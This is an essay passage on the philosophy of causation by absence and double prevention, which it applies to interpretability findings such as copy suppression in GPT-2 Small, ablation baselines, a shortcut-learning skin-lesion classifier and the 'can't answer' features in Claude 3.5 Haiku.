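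The size of the effect is also uncertain because some of the measured suppression may never reach the next step of the network. With patches of 64 by 64 pixels, the averages for VGG19 and ResNet-50 fell below zero, so the researchers must have measured them before ReLU. Suppose a channel has the values 4, 2, 0 and 0 at four positions, and a patch lowers the last one to −2. The average before ReLU falls from 1.5 to 1, but the average after ReLU stays at 1.5.

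Another experiment on ResNet-50 measured changes in predictions instead. For each correctly classified photograph, the researchers took the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches along the border. The prediction changed 84% of the time, compared with 8% for random patches. Most of this effect is probably unrelated to absence, because a patch that shows another animal is also evidence for that animal. When the researchers kept every neuron's activation from rising above its original value, predictions changed 8.2% of the time with the least activating patches and 3.5% with random ones. The difference of 4.7 percentage points is a much better estimate of the effect of suppression alone, though it reflects only one channel per photograph.

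The channels also seem to suppress related classes. One that is important for recognising Border Collies responds least to patches showing Leonbergers, another dog breed. This would help the network distinguish similar breeds by ruling some out. The researchers present only a few such examples, and for each they selected three of the eight patches by hand to make it easier to interpret. The full sets show that the channels respond to the absence of several different things.

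### A skin-lesion classifier with a shortcut

The clearest evidence that a network can rely on an absence comes from an experiment that controlled what was missing. In a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, benign lesions often appear next to a colourful sticker-like patch. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this pattern by adding a synthetic patch to every benign training image and no malignant ones. A network can then classify these images correctly by whether the patch is present, without using the lesion.

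An existing remedy penalizes attribution for "benign" inside the patch during training. The researchers added a second penalty for attribution inside the patch when the output is "malignant". They tested all three models on images without patches and on images with the pattern inverted, so that only malignant lesions had a patch. The table gives accuracy averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch | Average, inverted data |
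|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Penalty on "benign" only | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Penalty on both outputs | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

The middle row shows that the network relied on the patch's absence. The penalty had discouraged the network from treating the patch as evidence for "benign", but adding a patch to malignant images still cut accuracy from 0.88 to 0.17. The attribution maps suggest this happened because the patch had a strong negative attribution for "malignant". Penalising this negative attribution as well raised accuracy on those images to 0.43. With a vision transformer, the gain on the inverted data was smaller, from 0.56 to 0.60.

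On images without patches, the model with both penalties averaged 0.81, as did a model that had never seen the patches. Hesse and colleagues conclude from this that they removed the bias. But much of it seems to have remained, because a patch still halved the accuracy on malignant lesions in the inverted data. The first penalty may also have increased the reliance on absence, because it penalized using the patch as evidence for "benign", and the obvious alternative was to use it as evidence against "malignant".

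### Absence or competition

A fall in activation when a concept is added shows that the concept inhibits the neuron, but not that the network uses the concept's absence. In the green-pixel network, for example, the output for "green pixel" has a negative weight from the red and blue channel, so by the definition it encodes the absence of red and blue pixels. But every training image contains 8 to 12 of these pixels, so they are never absent during training, and their number carries no information about the class. The network has no constant terms, so the negative weight makes the red and blue pixels serve as a threshold that keeps this output low when there is no green pixel.

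Competition between classes can also satisfy the definition. Because of softmax, a Leonberger's snout lowers the probability of "Border Collie" even if it only raises the logit of "Leonberger". Hesse and colleagues accept that a neuron can encode a concept's absence this way, when the concept raises the activations of competing neurons before a normalisation step. Hamblin and colleagues treat softmax as a different mechanism from negative weights. If competition through softmax counts as encoded absence, every class probability encodes the absence of every other class, and the term no longer describes anything specific about how a particular network works. Measuring logits avoids this problem at the output, but not where a network normalises its activations in earlier layers.

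The definition can also miss inhibition that the network needs. If a duck's bill excites a banana detector by 6 and the rest of the duck inhibits it by 6, adding a whole duck to an empty picture leaves the detector at 0. By the definition, the detector doesn't encode the absence of ducks, even though without the inhibition it would respond to them. The inhibition is visible only if one adds the rest of the duck to a picture that already contains something yellow and curved.

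A more direct test would be to cut the negative connection and see which mistakes appear. In the green-pixel network, cutting the connection from the green channel to the "no green pixel" output would change nothing on images without green, because the weight there multiplies a zero. On images with a green pixel, that output would now stay high. If the network still classified those images correctly because its other output was high enough, the inhibition would not have been necessary. If it now classified them as "no green pixel", the correct answers would have depended on the green pixel silencing that output.

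## Counterfactual accounts: absences and double preventers as causes

Cutting a connection and looking for new mistakes tests whether a network's correct answers depend on that connection. On a counterfactual account of causation, such dependence makes something a cause. David Lewis gave the best-known account in 1973. Mueller (2024) explains in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that, on Lewis's account, an event E depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. When both events occurred, only the second condition needs checking. C is a cause of E if E depends on C, or if a chain of such dependences leads from C to E.

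Lewis restricts which counterfactuals count by excluding reasoning from an effect back to its causes. He rules out, for example, the reasoning that if a barometer had not fallen before a storm, the air pressure must have been higher, so there would have been no storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a related solution from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, who ask what would happen under an intervention. An intervention on C changes C in a way that can affect E only through C. Setting the barometer's needle by hand to a random position does not change the weather.

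Ablation comes close to this ideal because the experimenter overwrites one component's output without changing anything upstream. Changing the prompt is less precise. If we replace "love" in "All's fair in love and", head 10.7 no longer has that word to suppress, but the behavior of many other components also changes.

### The equations for a double prevention

Later accounts in this tradition often use structural equations, which give the value of each variable in terms of its immediate causes. In Hall's bomber case, let A stand for Billy's shot, T for Enemy's attempt to attack, B for Enemy shooting Suzy down, S for Suzy flying her mission, and C for the bombing. Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not:

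B = T · (1 − A)

C = S · (1 − B)

In the story, T, S and A are all 1, so B is 0 and C is 1. To find out what would have happened without Billy's shot, we set A to 0, keep T and S as they were, and recompute. B becomes 1 and C becomes 0. The bombing depends on the shot, so the double preventer is a cause under both Lewis's analysis and the main structural-equation accounts.

The equations treat a 0 like any other value, so the absence in the middle also counts as a cause. If we set B to 1 directly, C becomes 0, which means the bombing depends on Enemy's not shooting Suzy down.

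Substituting the first equation into the second gives

C = S · (1 − T · (1 − A))

Changing A from 0 to 1 therefore raises C by S · T. This product is 1 only if Suzy is flying and Enemy attacks. If Enemy had stayed on the ground, Billy's shot would have made no difference to the bombing.

### Reasons to accept the verdict

One reason to count absences and double preventers as causes is practical. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, describes vandals who steal a stop sign and an accident at the junction several hours later. No physical process connects the theft to the accident, but the accident would not have happened with the sign in place. Anyone who wants to prevent accidents there has good reason to protect the sign. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many scientists and statisticians find it natural to think of causes as handles for changing their effects, and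 the theft fits that description. The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that inhibit a refusal also fit it, since changing them can change whether the model answers.

It is also hard to accept that double preventers are not causes. If they are not, then pulling the trigger of a cocked gun does not cause the shot, since it only moves the catch that holds the hammer back.

Lewis came to accept absences as causes. Hitchcock notes that Lewis's earlier papers often read as though causes and effects must be events that actually happen, but by 2000 Lewis was defending causation by omission. In the same later work, he redefined causation in terms of influence, so that anything that substantially alters when or how an event happens is a cause of it, even if it doesn't determine whether the event happens. Suppose heavy rain in April keeps a forest too damp to burn in May, and lightning sets it alight in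 June. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May. On Lewis's view, the rain is a cause of the June fire. Jonathan Bennett had argued that something that merely delays a fire is not a cause of it.

Influence suits neural networks because researchers usually measure how much a score changes. A head that raises the probability of "war" from 0.7 to 0.9 by suppressing "love" has an influence even if "war" would have been the model's top prediction anyway. But almost every component changes almost every score a little, so researchers keep only those whose effect exceeds some threshold. Mueller points out that this threshold is arbitrary and turns a graded measurement back into a list of causes and non-causes.

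### Too many absences

Accepting absences as causes creates a difficulty, which Hitchcock illustrates with a gardener who neglects to water some flowers. The flowers die, and they would have lived if the gardener had watered them. But they would also have lived if the Queen of England or anyone else had watered them, so everyone's failure to water them seems to be a cause of their death.

The same difficulty arises in a network, although this extends the philosophers' argument to a case they don't discuss. Only a small fraction of the features in Lindsey and colleagues' replacement model are active on any one prompt. When the model answers "Basketball", the answer depends on the "can't answer" features being inactive. It presumably also depends on many other features being inactive, such as any feature that would make the model reply in French if someone activated it strongly enough.

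The usual reply is that some alternatives matter more than others. Joseph Halpern and others add information to the equations about which values are normal, or defaults. Gardeners normally water their flowers and nobody expects the Queen to, so we compare what happened with a case in which the gardener watered them rather than one in which the Queen did.

People's judgments about prevention seem to follow this pattern. Hitchcock discusses a fielder who catches a cricket ball that was heading for a wall with a window behind it. The wall would have protected the window anyway, and most people deny that the catch prevented the window from breaking. They are more willing to credit the catch if a second fielder stands in place of the wall, and less willing if the window is on the moon. The window would have survived without the catch in all three cases, but the cases differ in how far-fetched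 it is to imagine the other protection failing.

Defaults also help distinguish cases whose equations are identical. In the stone courtyard, there is no fire if the sprinkler runs or if there is no fuel, and both conditions hold. In another case, a bottle breaks if Suzy's rock or Billy's hits it, and both hit it at once. The equations and values are the same, but most people would call each rock a cause but not the sprinkler, so something besides the equations must distinguish the cases. Critics object that causation does not seem to depend on what is normal, and that theories with defaults face counterexamples of their own.

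### An ablation baseline as a default

An experimenter who ablates a component has to choose what to put in its place, which amounts to choosing a default. This comparison is an inference from these theories, but another of Hitchcock's cases makes it natural. A man has a stroke that would have been less likely if his blood pressure had been lower and more likely if it had been higher. Hitchcock holds that there is no absolute fact about whether the man's actual blood pressure caused the stroke, because the answer depends on which alternative it is compared with.

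A head's output could also have been larger or smaller than it was. In the made-up vocabulary, "love" starts with a logit of 5, "war" has 4 and a third token has 2. Suppose that a head subtracts 2 from "love" on this prompt, 1.5 on average over many prompts, and 3 on one other prompt. In the intact model, the probability of "war" on this prompt is 0.67.

| Replacement for the head's output | Logit of "love" | Probability of "war" |
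|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 0.26 |
| Average over many prompts | 3.5 | 0.57 |
| Output on the other prompt | 2 | 0.79 |

The head is a strong double preventer of "love" in favour of "war" when its output is compared with zero, and a weak one when its output is compared with its average. Compared with its output on the other prompt, it made "war" less likely because it suppressed "love" less.

Mueller treats all three replacements as counterfactuals and judges them partly by whether the component could naturally take the new value. On this view, zero is hard to justify unless it is the unit's default value, as it is for sparse autoencoder features. An average can also be unnatural. If the joint activity of two neurons always lies on a circle, their average is the circle's centre, a state that never occurs.

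The average also defines what is normal in purely statistical terms. If a gardener never waters the flowers, this week's neglect is normal and would not count as a cause. Mean ablation similarly misses the effect of a head that subtracts 1 from a logit on every input. We can say that gardeners are supposed to water flowers, but no such norm applies to a head, so nothing outside the experiment determines which default is right.

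Using zero has the opposite drawback for absences. An inactive feature is already at zero, so ablating it changes nothing, and ablation alone cannot show that an answer depends on a feature being inactive. On the Michael Jordan question, the direct test would raise the "can't answer" features to the level they reach for Michael Batkin and check whether "Basketball" disappears. Mueller recommends injecting activity into inactive components as a general practice, alongside ablating active ones. Injection reintroduces the Queen of England problem, since raising an irrelevant feature far enough may also change the answer. Limiting the injected activity to levels that the feature reaches on comparable prompts would exclude many such cases.

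### Chains of dependence that break

Lewis's use of chains leads to a different objection. In an example Mueller takes from Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but it would be odd to conclude that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

Let R stand for the boulder rolling, D for ducking, H for being hit and L for living:

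D = R

H = R · (1 − D)

L = 1 − H

Substituting R for D gives H = R · (1 − R), which is 0 whether R is 0 or 1. The hiker lives either way, so L does not depend on R. Ducking is a double preventer because it prevents a hit that would have prevented survival. The boulder creates the threat and also triggers the response that removes it. On Lewis's 1973 analysis, the boulder is a cause of the hiker's survival because each step in the chain holds. Some philosophers accept this to keep causation transitive. Others, followed by Mueller, hold that causation is transitive only under certain conditions.

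Copy suppression has a similar structure, though the comparison is again an extrapolation from the philosophy. Earlier components predict "love", which triggers head 10.7 to suppress "love", and this suppression makes "war" more likely. In the three-token example, removing the head alone lowers the probability of "war" from 0.67 to 0.26. Removing the prediction instead, so that "love" has a logit of 0 and the head has nothing to respond to, raises the probability of "war" from 0.67 to 0.87. The prediction therefore makes "war" less likely overall, even though the suppression it triggers makes "war" more likely.

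Hitchcock distinguishes a component effect, which runs along one route, from a net effect, which combines all routes. Birth control pills can promote blood clots by one route and still reduce them overall, because they prevent pregnancies, which also promote clots. The prediction of "love" likewise has a component effect in favour of "war" and a net effect against it.

It is less clear how common such broken chains are in networks. Mueller discusses two sets of conditions, due to Halpern, under which C depends on A if B depends on A and C depends on B. The first set requires two values of A that produce different values of B. The first value of B must produce one value of C, and the second values of A and B must together produce a different value of C. The boulder example fails this test because the hiker lives in both cases. The second set requires that each value of B can be produced by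 some value of A, and that every path from A to C passes through B.

Mueller argues that networks will rarely meet either set of conditions. Many neurons contribute to B, so A alone seldom determines its value, and the number of paths around B grows exponentially with the distance between layers. A bottleneck such as the whole residual stream would be an exception, but it is too coarse to interpret. The argument is a good reason not to assume that dependence carries through from A to C, but it doesn't show how often this fails, because on a single prompt all the other neurons have definite values and changing A alone gives B a definite new value. Researchers then have to measure whether C changes.

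The issue affects which features a circuit leaves out. An earlier study found a circuit in Pythia 70M for continuing numbered lists. In that circuit, a feature for "the next item in a series" appeared in layer 3 with no inputs. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activity as the target instead of the model's output. Features for particular numbers then appeared in the first layer, followed by features for lists of numbers in any order and, in the next layer, features for increasing sequences. These features help explain how the model recognises a series, but the original circuit did not include them.

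But keeping every local dependence would make a circuit unreadable. Mueller's search also found features for a particular citation format, probably because of the texts used. Mueller recommends keeping some local dependences and reading each connection as a claim only about the two nodes it links. If a circuit diagram shows A inhibiting B and B inhibiting C, the experimenter still has to test whether A helps C.

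### Causes hidden by other causes

When Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have, the breaking does not depend on Suzy's throw. Lewis's chains of dependence do not help, because Billy's rock is already on its way when Suzy's hits, so the breaking does not depend on that impact either. Many structural-equation accounts respond by holding some actual facts fixed, such as the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw counts as a cause.

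Measuring a component's direct effect in a network works in much the same way. The method holds later components at their original outputs, so no backup can compensate. This is why the Name Movers in GPT-2 Small can show large direct effects even though removing all three reduces performance very little.

Mueller cites backup heads as an example of preemption, and says that ordinary ablation would find the preempting component but miss the backup unless the researcher removed the preempting component first. Mueller is right about the backup, but the claim about the preempting component doesn't fit Mueller's own description, in which the backup produces the effect as soon as that component is gone. Ablating the preempting component would then leave the output unchanged, so the ablation would miss both. Ablation finds the preempting component only if the backup makes up for only part of the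 loss, or if the experimenter keeps the backup from responding.

Unfortunately, holding facts fixed also makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival. If we keep the boulder bearing down on the hiker but remove its earlier fall, which prompted the ducking, the hiker dies. An experimenter could do the same in the "love" and "war" example by hiding the prediction of "love" from head 10.7 while letting it reach the output, and "war" would fall to 0.26. This is a useful measurement of the prediction's effect along one route, and it is misleading only if someone reports it as the overall effect. Hitchcock's wider thesis supports reporting both effects, since he argues that there are many causal relations and that looking for the single correct one is a mistake.

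Mueller also mentions newer theories, including work by Holger Andreas and Mario Günther, that address both problems. Their approach keeps the equations but removes enough information about what happened that the equations no longer determine whether the effect occurred. Something is then a cause if adding it back determines that the effect occurred, whichever other actual facts are also added back, and if its absence would not have determined the same thing.

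In the bomber case, suppose we keep only the facts that Suzy is flying and Enemy attacks. The equations then do not determine whether the bombing happens until we add Billy's shot, so the shot is a cause. In the hiker case, the boulder is not a cause of the hike continuing. Given that the hiker set out, the equations already guarantee this effect, with or without a boulder. If we drop the fact that the hiker set out, adding the boulder does not determine whether the hike continues. The approach therefore separates the double preventer from the boulder, which the method of holding facts fixed does not. It still does not distinguish the idle sprinkler from a rock that hits the bottle, because their equations match.

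Mueller doubts that theories based on inference would give researchers good evidence of causation rather than strong correlation. A more basic obstacle for circuits is that the approach needs equations relating heads or features to one another, which are usually what the researcher is trying to discover.

Two causes can also make each other hard to detect when neither preempts the other. Suppose either of two neurons alone brings a third to 0.98 of its maximum activation, and both together bring it to nearly 1. Removing either one lowers the third neuron's activation by about 0.02, while removing both almost silences it. An experimenter who removes one neuron at a time might conclude that neither is a cause. Mueller expects this to matter because trained networks contain a lot of redundancy, but acknowledges that no one has yet demonstrated a clear case in a large language model. The effects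 of components that do similar work often add up, and then each component can still be detected by removing it alone.

Mueller nevertheless recommends keeping counterfactual methods. Some rival theories are appealing because counterfactuals are hard to observe, as in medicine, where no one can see how the same patient would have fared without the drug. But in a neural network, a researcher can set any component to any value and rerun the model. Mueller's proposed remedies are further experiments of this kind, such as changing several components together and testing methods on small networks built with known backups.

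### How far a dependence extends

Mueller also recommends finding circuits on varied texts and checking them on other texts that differ in controlled ways. Woodward's work offers a philosophical reason for this. He holds that dependences, including those involving double prevention, vary in stability, which is how well they survive changes in background conditions. People are more willing to call the stable ones causes.

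The bombing depends on Billy's shot only while Enemy is attacking, no other escort is near and Suzy keeps to her course. A more stable example is found in the bacterium *E. coli*, where a protein blocks the genes for digesting lactose. When lactose is present, a substance made from lactose disables the protein, and the genes become active. This is also double prevention, but it works in a wide range of conditions, as long as the bacterium meets lactose and has no better food.

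Woodward's point can be extended to attention heads. A double preventer makes a difference of S · T, so its average effect depends on how often the threat T is present. The templates in the names task always include a repeated name that competes with the right one. If a threat arises in all of 100 such sentences but in only 5 of 100 passages of ordinary text, a head that always removes it will look twenty times as important on the task as in ordinary text.

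A dependence that disappears because there is no threat does not count against the description of the head, but if the threat is present and the head fails to respond, the description was too broad. For example, head 19.1 of GPT-2 Medium lowers the wrong name's score in the names task but does not lower the wrong colours' scores in the coloured-objects task, although it helped when Merullo and colleagues forced it to attend to those colours. The head's effect on a token it attends to is therefore more stable than where it attends.

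Changing one background condition at a time can show which conditions a component's effect depends on. GPT-2 Small made many more errors on the names task when Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the correct name, "Mary". The S-Inhibition Heads' help in the original sentences therefore probably depended on the correct name appearing only once.

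## Process accounts: why a double preventer may not be a cause

On a counterfactual account, Billy's shot is a cause of the bombing even though nothing travels from his dogfight to Suzy's plane. Process accounts deny that the shot is a cause, because they require a continuous process that transmits something from a cause to its effect.

The best-known process account is the conserved-quantity theory of the philosophers Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe. Conserved quantities, such as energy, momentum and electric charge, are those whose total stays the same in an interaction. Dowe's *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* defines a causal process as the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity. A causal interaction occurs when two such paths meet and the objects exchange some of that quantity.

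If someone throws a rock through a window, the rock carries momentum from the hand and transfers some of it to the glass, so the throw causes the breakage. If nobody throws a rock, the window stays whole, and a counterfactual account can count the absence of a throw as a cause, because a throw would have broken the window. The conserved-quantity theory can't, because no object connects the throw that never happened with the window.

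In the bomber case, Billy's shot causes the crash because his bullets carry momentum to Enemy's plane. But no process leads from the crash to Suzy's target, so the shot does not cause the bombing.

### Quasi-causation

Dowe does not dismiss such cases as unimportant. He calls the relation in them quasi-causation and defines it using counterfactuals about real causation. On his definition, A prevented B if A occurred, B did not, and there was some x for which two things hold:

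- A interacted causally with a process that x had started;
- x would have caused B if A had not occurred.

For example, someone might prevent a terrorist attack by blowing up the terrorists' van. The explosion interacts with a plan already in progress that would otherwise have led to the attack. By a similar definition, failing to do A quasi-caused B if something else caused B, and doing A would have prevented B by interacting with that other cause.

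Double prevention also counts as quasi-causation, because an intermediate step is something that did not happen. Dowe's example is a woman who hides a man's medicine, so that he doesn't take it and dies. Dowe and the counterfactual theorist agree that the man would have lived if she had left the medicine alone, but they disagree about whether that makes hiding it a cause of his death.

Ordinary judgments don't follow this distinction closely. Most people would say that holding someone's head under water causes death, but on this theory it only quasi-causes death, because it works by keeping oxygen out. Yet hardly anyone would say that they caused penguins' deaths by failing to fly to the Antarctic and stop a shark. Dowe argues that people treat some quasi-causes as causes because it is often hard to tell whether an event is positive or negative, and because the two relations are nearly interchangeable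 in practice. Like a cause, a quasi-cause can be a means to an end, raise the chance of an outcome, and help to explain it. He concludes that the distinction matters only in metaphysics.

### How a muscle contracts

Schaffer (2000), in *Causation by Disconnection*, argues that process accounts exclude too many causes. In many ordinary mechanisms, a cause works by removing something that prevents the effect. This is how a trigger releases the spring of a cocked gun and how calcium makes a muscle contract.

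A muscle fibre contains filaments of two proteins, myosin and actin. It contracts when small heads on the myosin bind to the actin and pull. In a resting muscle, the heads already hold energy from ATP, the cell's fuel, but another protein, tropomyosin, lies along the actin and covers the sites where they would bind. A nerve signal makes the fibre release calcium ions from internal stores, and the calcium binds to troponin, a protein attached to the tropomyosin. *The Protein Switch of Muscle Contraction*, in Scientific American, describes how this changes the shape of both proteins. The tropomyosin moves aside, and the myosin heads bind and pull.

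calcium ⊣ blocking by tropomyosin ⊣ contraction

The energy that shortens the muscle comes from ATP. Calcium interacts physically with troponin, but it contributes to the contraction by removing the block. Nerve cells work similarly. Closed channels in the membrane keep sodium ions out, and an impulse begins when the channels open and the ions flow in.

If removing a block is not causing, then no nerve signal has ever caused a movement. Even in the example of the rock and the window, the throw still causes the window to break, but the decision to throw could only quasi-cause it, because the arm moved when calcium removed a block.

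The conserved-quantity theory can accept this result. Dowe says that preventions and omissions may be much more common than people recognise, and that smoking, for instance, may lead to heart disease by stopping some normal process. He also places little weight on matching intuitions, so the muscle example is stronger evidence against a process account meant to fit how biologists use the word "cause" than against Dowe's. In a later exchange with Dowe, Schaffer argued that causation involving absences gives us everything we could want from causation. If quasi-causes explain, predict and serve as means just as causes do, it is hard to see why we should distinguish the two.

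### Hall's two kinds of causation

Hall argues that each side is right about a different relation. He begins with five claims that people find plausible:

- Dependence: if one event would not have happened without another, separate event, the other is a cause of it.
- Omissions: the failure of an event to occur can be a cause or an effect.
- Locality: a continuous series of intermediate causes connects a cause to its effect.
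- Intrinsicness: whether a process is causal depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature.
- Transitivity: a cause of a cause of an event is also a cause of that event.

Double prevention brings the first claim into conflict with each of the last three. Locality fails because Billy's dogfight is far from Suzy and nothing connects them. Hall argues that omissions, such as Enemy's failure to approach and to fire, do not fill the gap. If these omissions are anywhere, they are where Enemy would have met Suzy, and if she would have swerved to avoid him, that place is not on the route she actually took.

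Hall tests intrinsicness by supposing that Enemy was waiting for radio orders when Billy shot him down. In one version, Enemy's base was about to order an attack on Suzy, and in the other it was about to call him home. Billy's shot and Suzy's flight are exactly alike in both versions, but the bombing depends on the shot only in the first. Whether the shot is a cause therefore depends on something outside the process.

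Transitivity fails here, as it does with the boulder and the hiker. If it held, the alarm clock that got Enemy out of bed would count as a cause of the bombing, although it only created a threat that Billy then removed.

Hall keeps all five claims by dividing them between two relations. Dependence satisfies the first two and production the other three. Suzy's rock produces the bottle's breaking, although the bottle would have broken anyway. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but the shot does not produce it. Hall thinks production is the more central idea, since people readily call Suzy's throw a cause but hesitate to call Billy's shot one. He still counts dependence as causal because of its role in explanations and decisions. He admits that he has no positive argument for this exact grouping and treats it as a working hypothesis.

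A case that combines double prevention with preemption is hard for this view to handle. Suppose a second escort would have shot Enemy down a moment later if Billy had missed. The bombing no longer depends on Billy's shot, and the shot still doesn't produce the bombing, so the shot is not a cause in either sense. Yet Billy still removed the threat. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 Small have nearly this structure, because head 11.10 suppresses "love" more when head 10.7 is missing. If head 11.10 fully compensated, the probability of "war" would not depend on head 10.7, even though head 10.7 had been suppressing the rival word.

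### Powers that no longer meet opposition

Mumford and Anjum deny that double prevention is causation. For them, causation happens when a thing exercises a power, often by passing it on. A fire makes a person's body hot, for example, and the body can then heat something else. In double prevention, the intermediate preventer never exercises its power. They describe the case as two failures of causation, which do not add up to a cause. When billiard balls 3 and 4 collide, the causes are their momentum and direction. The earlier collision helps explain why nothing got in their way.

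They treat absences similarly. The air constantly draws moisture from a plant, and regular watering balances this. When the watering stops, the air goes on drying the plant and kills it. The lack of water adds no power, but leaves the air's power unopposed. People explain the plant's death by the missing water, and not by the absence of a man-eating tiger, because water used to be there and would have kept the plant alive.

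Mumford and Anjum agree that the plant would have lived if someone had watered it. They hold that the powers of air and water make this counterfactual true, whereas Lewis held that causation consists in the counterfactual itself. The two sides can therefore predict the same experimental outcome.

Unlike the conserved-quantity theory, a powers theory allows a part of a neural network that only reduces an outcome to be causally active, even if the outcome happens anyway. A draught, for example, still exercises its power to cool a room when a stronger radiator warms the room up.

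### Interrupting and blocking

Skow holds that double prevention is causation when it interrupts a prevention already under way, but not when it blocks one that has yet to begin. If two pillars lean against each other and someone pushes one away, the push causes the other to fall, because the first pillar had been holding it up until then. The same is true of the muscle, because tropomyosin was already covering the binding sites when the calcium arrived. Skow therefore sides with Schaffer about muscles and guns and with Dowe about Billy's shot.

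Stopping a preventer counts as blocking if the preventer has not yet begun to prevent anything, even if it is already under way. Skow discusses a real case in which some brothers set out to kill Ross. Someone sent a telegram to warn him, but a judge sent another telling the operator not to deliver it, and the brothers killed Ross. The judge's act was blocking because the warning, though on its way, had not yet hindered the killers at all.

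Skow mainly argues that the usual objections apply only to blocking a preventer, not to interrupting one. A preventer that is already at work has to be in contact with whatever it holds back, which satisfies locality. Cases like Enemy's alarm clock must involve a threat that never succeeds, but an interrupted preventer has succeeded for a while. Interruption also needs no omission as a link, because when the catch in the gun stops pressing on the spring, that is a change and therefore a positive event. Skow acknowledges that the argument about contact is not a proof, and that defeating these objections only indirectly supports the claim that interrupting is causation.

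One difficulty with this view is that it counts switching off a dying patient's life support as causing the death, because doing so interrupts a prevention, whereas many people regard it as allowing the patient to die. Skow suggests that switching it off may be morally equivalent to allowing the death when it returns the patient to a state in which it would have been permissible to leave them. Another difficulty, which he accepts, is that the boundary between preparing to prevent something and preventing it is vague.

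### What a process would be in a network

None of these philosophers applies their account to transformers, so what follows extends their arguments. Whether a double preventer in a transformer is a cause on these accounts depends on what one takes a process in the network to be.

The most literal candidate is the electricity in the hardware. Charge and energy are conserved quantities, so the conserved-quantity theory applies to a chip unchanged. But it doesn't single out the components that affect the answer. If physical contact is enough, nearly every component is connected to every later one, because the chip reads and multiplies a component's output whether or not it affects the answer. If the energy has to come from the cause, almost nothing in a computer causes anything, because a transistor is only a switch. The voltage at one terminal lowers a barrier to current between two others,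 but that current comes from the power supply, much as the energy for a muscle contraction comes from ATP.

A vector in the residual stream is a more useful candidate. The stream keeps what a head adds to it, so the vector travels from the head to the logits somewhat like a rock in flight. A later layer can cancel the vector and the final step rescales it, so it isn't a conserved quantity, but something still leaves the cause and arrives at the effect, as in the physical theory.

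One could also define a process as a chain of active features, each of which raises or lowers the activity of the next. This definition is closest to Hall's neuron diagrams. On the Michael Jordan question, the chain from the known-answer features leads to the "can't answer" features, which are weak or inactive. If they are fully inactive, the chain stops there, and the known-answer features don't produce "Basketball" by that route.

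### A vector that arrives and a copy that is never made

Head 10.7 lowers the logit of "love" by adding a vector that reaches the output. If a vector in the residual stream counts as the process, the head produces the low logit, even though its effect is to prevent something. Mumford and Anjum could also say that the head exercises a power against "love".

The head affects "war" less directly. It leaves the logit of "war" unchanged but lowers the logit of "love", which softmax uses in computing the probability of "war". The effect therefore reaches "war" without a gap like the one between Billy and Suzy. The intermediate preventer is also weakened rather than absent, since "love" keeps some of its probability.

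The S-Inhibition Heads work differently, because they act through the Name Movers' attention. In the earlier made-up example, they raised the logit difference by 2.5. Of that, 1.5 came from preventing copying of "John", so no vector carried it to the logits. The other 1 came from extra copying of "Mary". A vector did carry this part to the logits, but the Name Mover wrote that vector using information from the position of "Mary", and the S-Inhibition Heads only increased its size.

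| What counts as producing the answer | Share of the 2.5 due to the S-Inhibition Heads |
|---|---|
| Their own vector must reach the logits | 0 |
| They may also strengthen what another head writes | 1 |
| The logit difference need only depend on them | 2.5 |

The difference between the last two rows is open to dispute. The Name Mover still adds 0.5 to the logit of "John", and the S-Inhibition Heads helped set that number. One could argue that the remaining 0.5 carries their influence, so all of the 2.5 has a process behind it. Whether the same argument works when the remaining amount is exactly zero depends on whether a zero counts as an absence.

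### Whether a zero is an absence

When inhibition keeps a unit below its threshold, the computer still calculates the unit's output, stores a zero, and multiplies that zero by the weights of the next layer. This weakens Hall's argument from locality, because the zero has a definite location in memory, and the computer reads it from there to calculate the next layer. In the bomber case, by contrast, Enemy's failure to attack has no clear location and may not lie on Suzy's route. The arguments from intrinsicness and transitivity are unaffected, since they don't depend on where the omission is.

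Whether a network contains an absence can also depend on which variables one chooses. Suppose that a unit h has the value 0 or 1 and subtracts 6 from an answer's logit when it is active. A feature A silences h, which is double prevention. Now define g as 1 − h. Then

−6h = −6 + 6g

and the logit is the same on every input. In terms of g, however, A activates a unit that promotes the answer, and the −6 is a constant. A chain with an absence in the middle has become a chain of two active parts.

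One reason to prefer h is that it is the variable the network computes, and at zero it adds nothing to the next layer. If h is active on only a few inputs, it is also natural to treat zero as its resting state. But the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are active by default in chats, so zero is the unusual state for them, and describing it as a mere absence seems less natural.

Tiehen, in *The Role Functionalist Theory of Absences*, offers a way to accept both descriptions. He argues that the absences that act as causes are second-order properties, that is, properties of having some other property that plays a certain causal role. For example, a gardener who fails to water a plant is always doing something else instead, such as reading indoors. By extension, a feature's inactivity could be a real state of the network, and the stored zero would fill the role.

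Dowe treats uncertainty about whether an event is positive or negative as a gap in our knowledge. But a researcher can know every number in a network and still have to choose between h and g. So if process accounts apply to features, what counts as present or absent depends partly on that choice. Dowe could reply that his theory concerns physical objects, but then it would not apply to features as such.

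### Whether layer order can stand in for time

Skow's distinction depends on time, because an intermediate preventer must already be at work before something can stop it. In a forward pass, one run of the network from the input tokens to the logits, a silenced feature is inactive from the start. Silencing it, as happens on the Michael Jordan question, is therefore blocking, which Skow does not count as causation. He complains that neuron diagrams misrepresent the cocked gun, because the middle neuron stays silent and never inhibits anything. That silent neuron does, however, accurately represent a silenced unit in a forward pass.

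Head 10.7 is also a blocker with respect to the competition in the softmax, because it acts before that competition begins. It looks more like an interrupter because earlier layers have already written a prediction of "love" into the stream when it acts. But "love" takes probability from "war" only in the softmax at the end. Until then, the prediction is like the warning telegram, which was on its way but had not yet stopped anyone.

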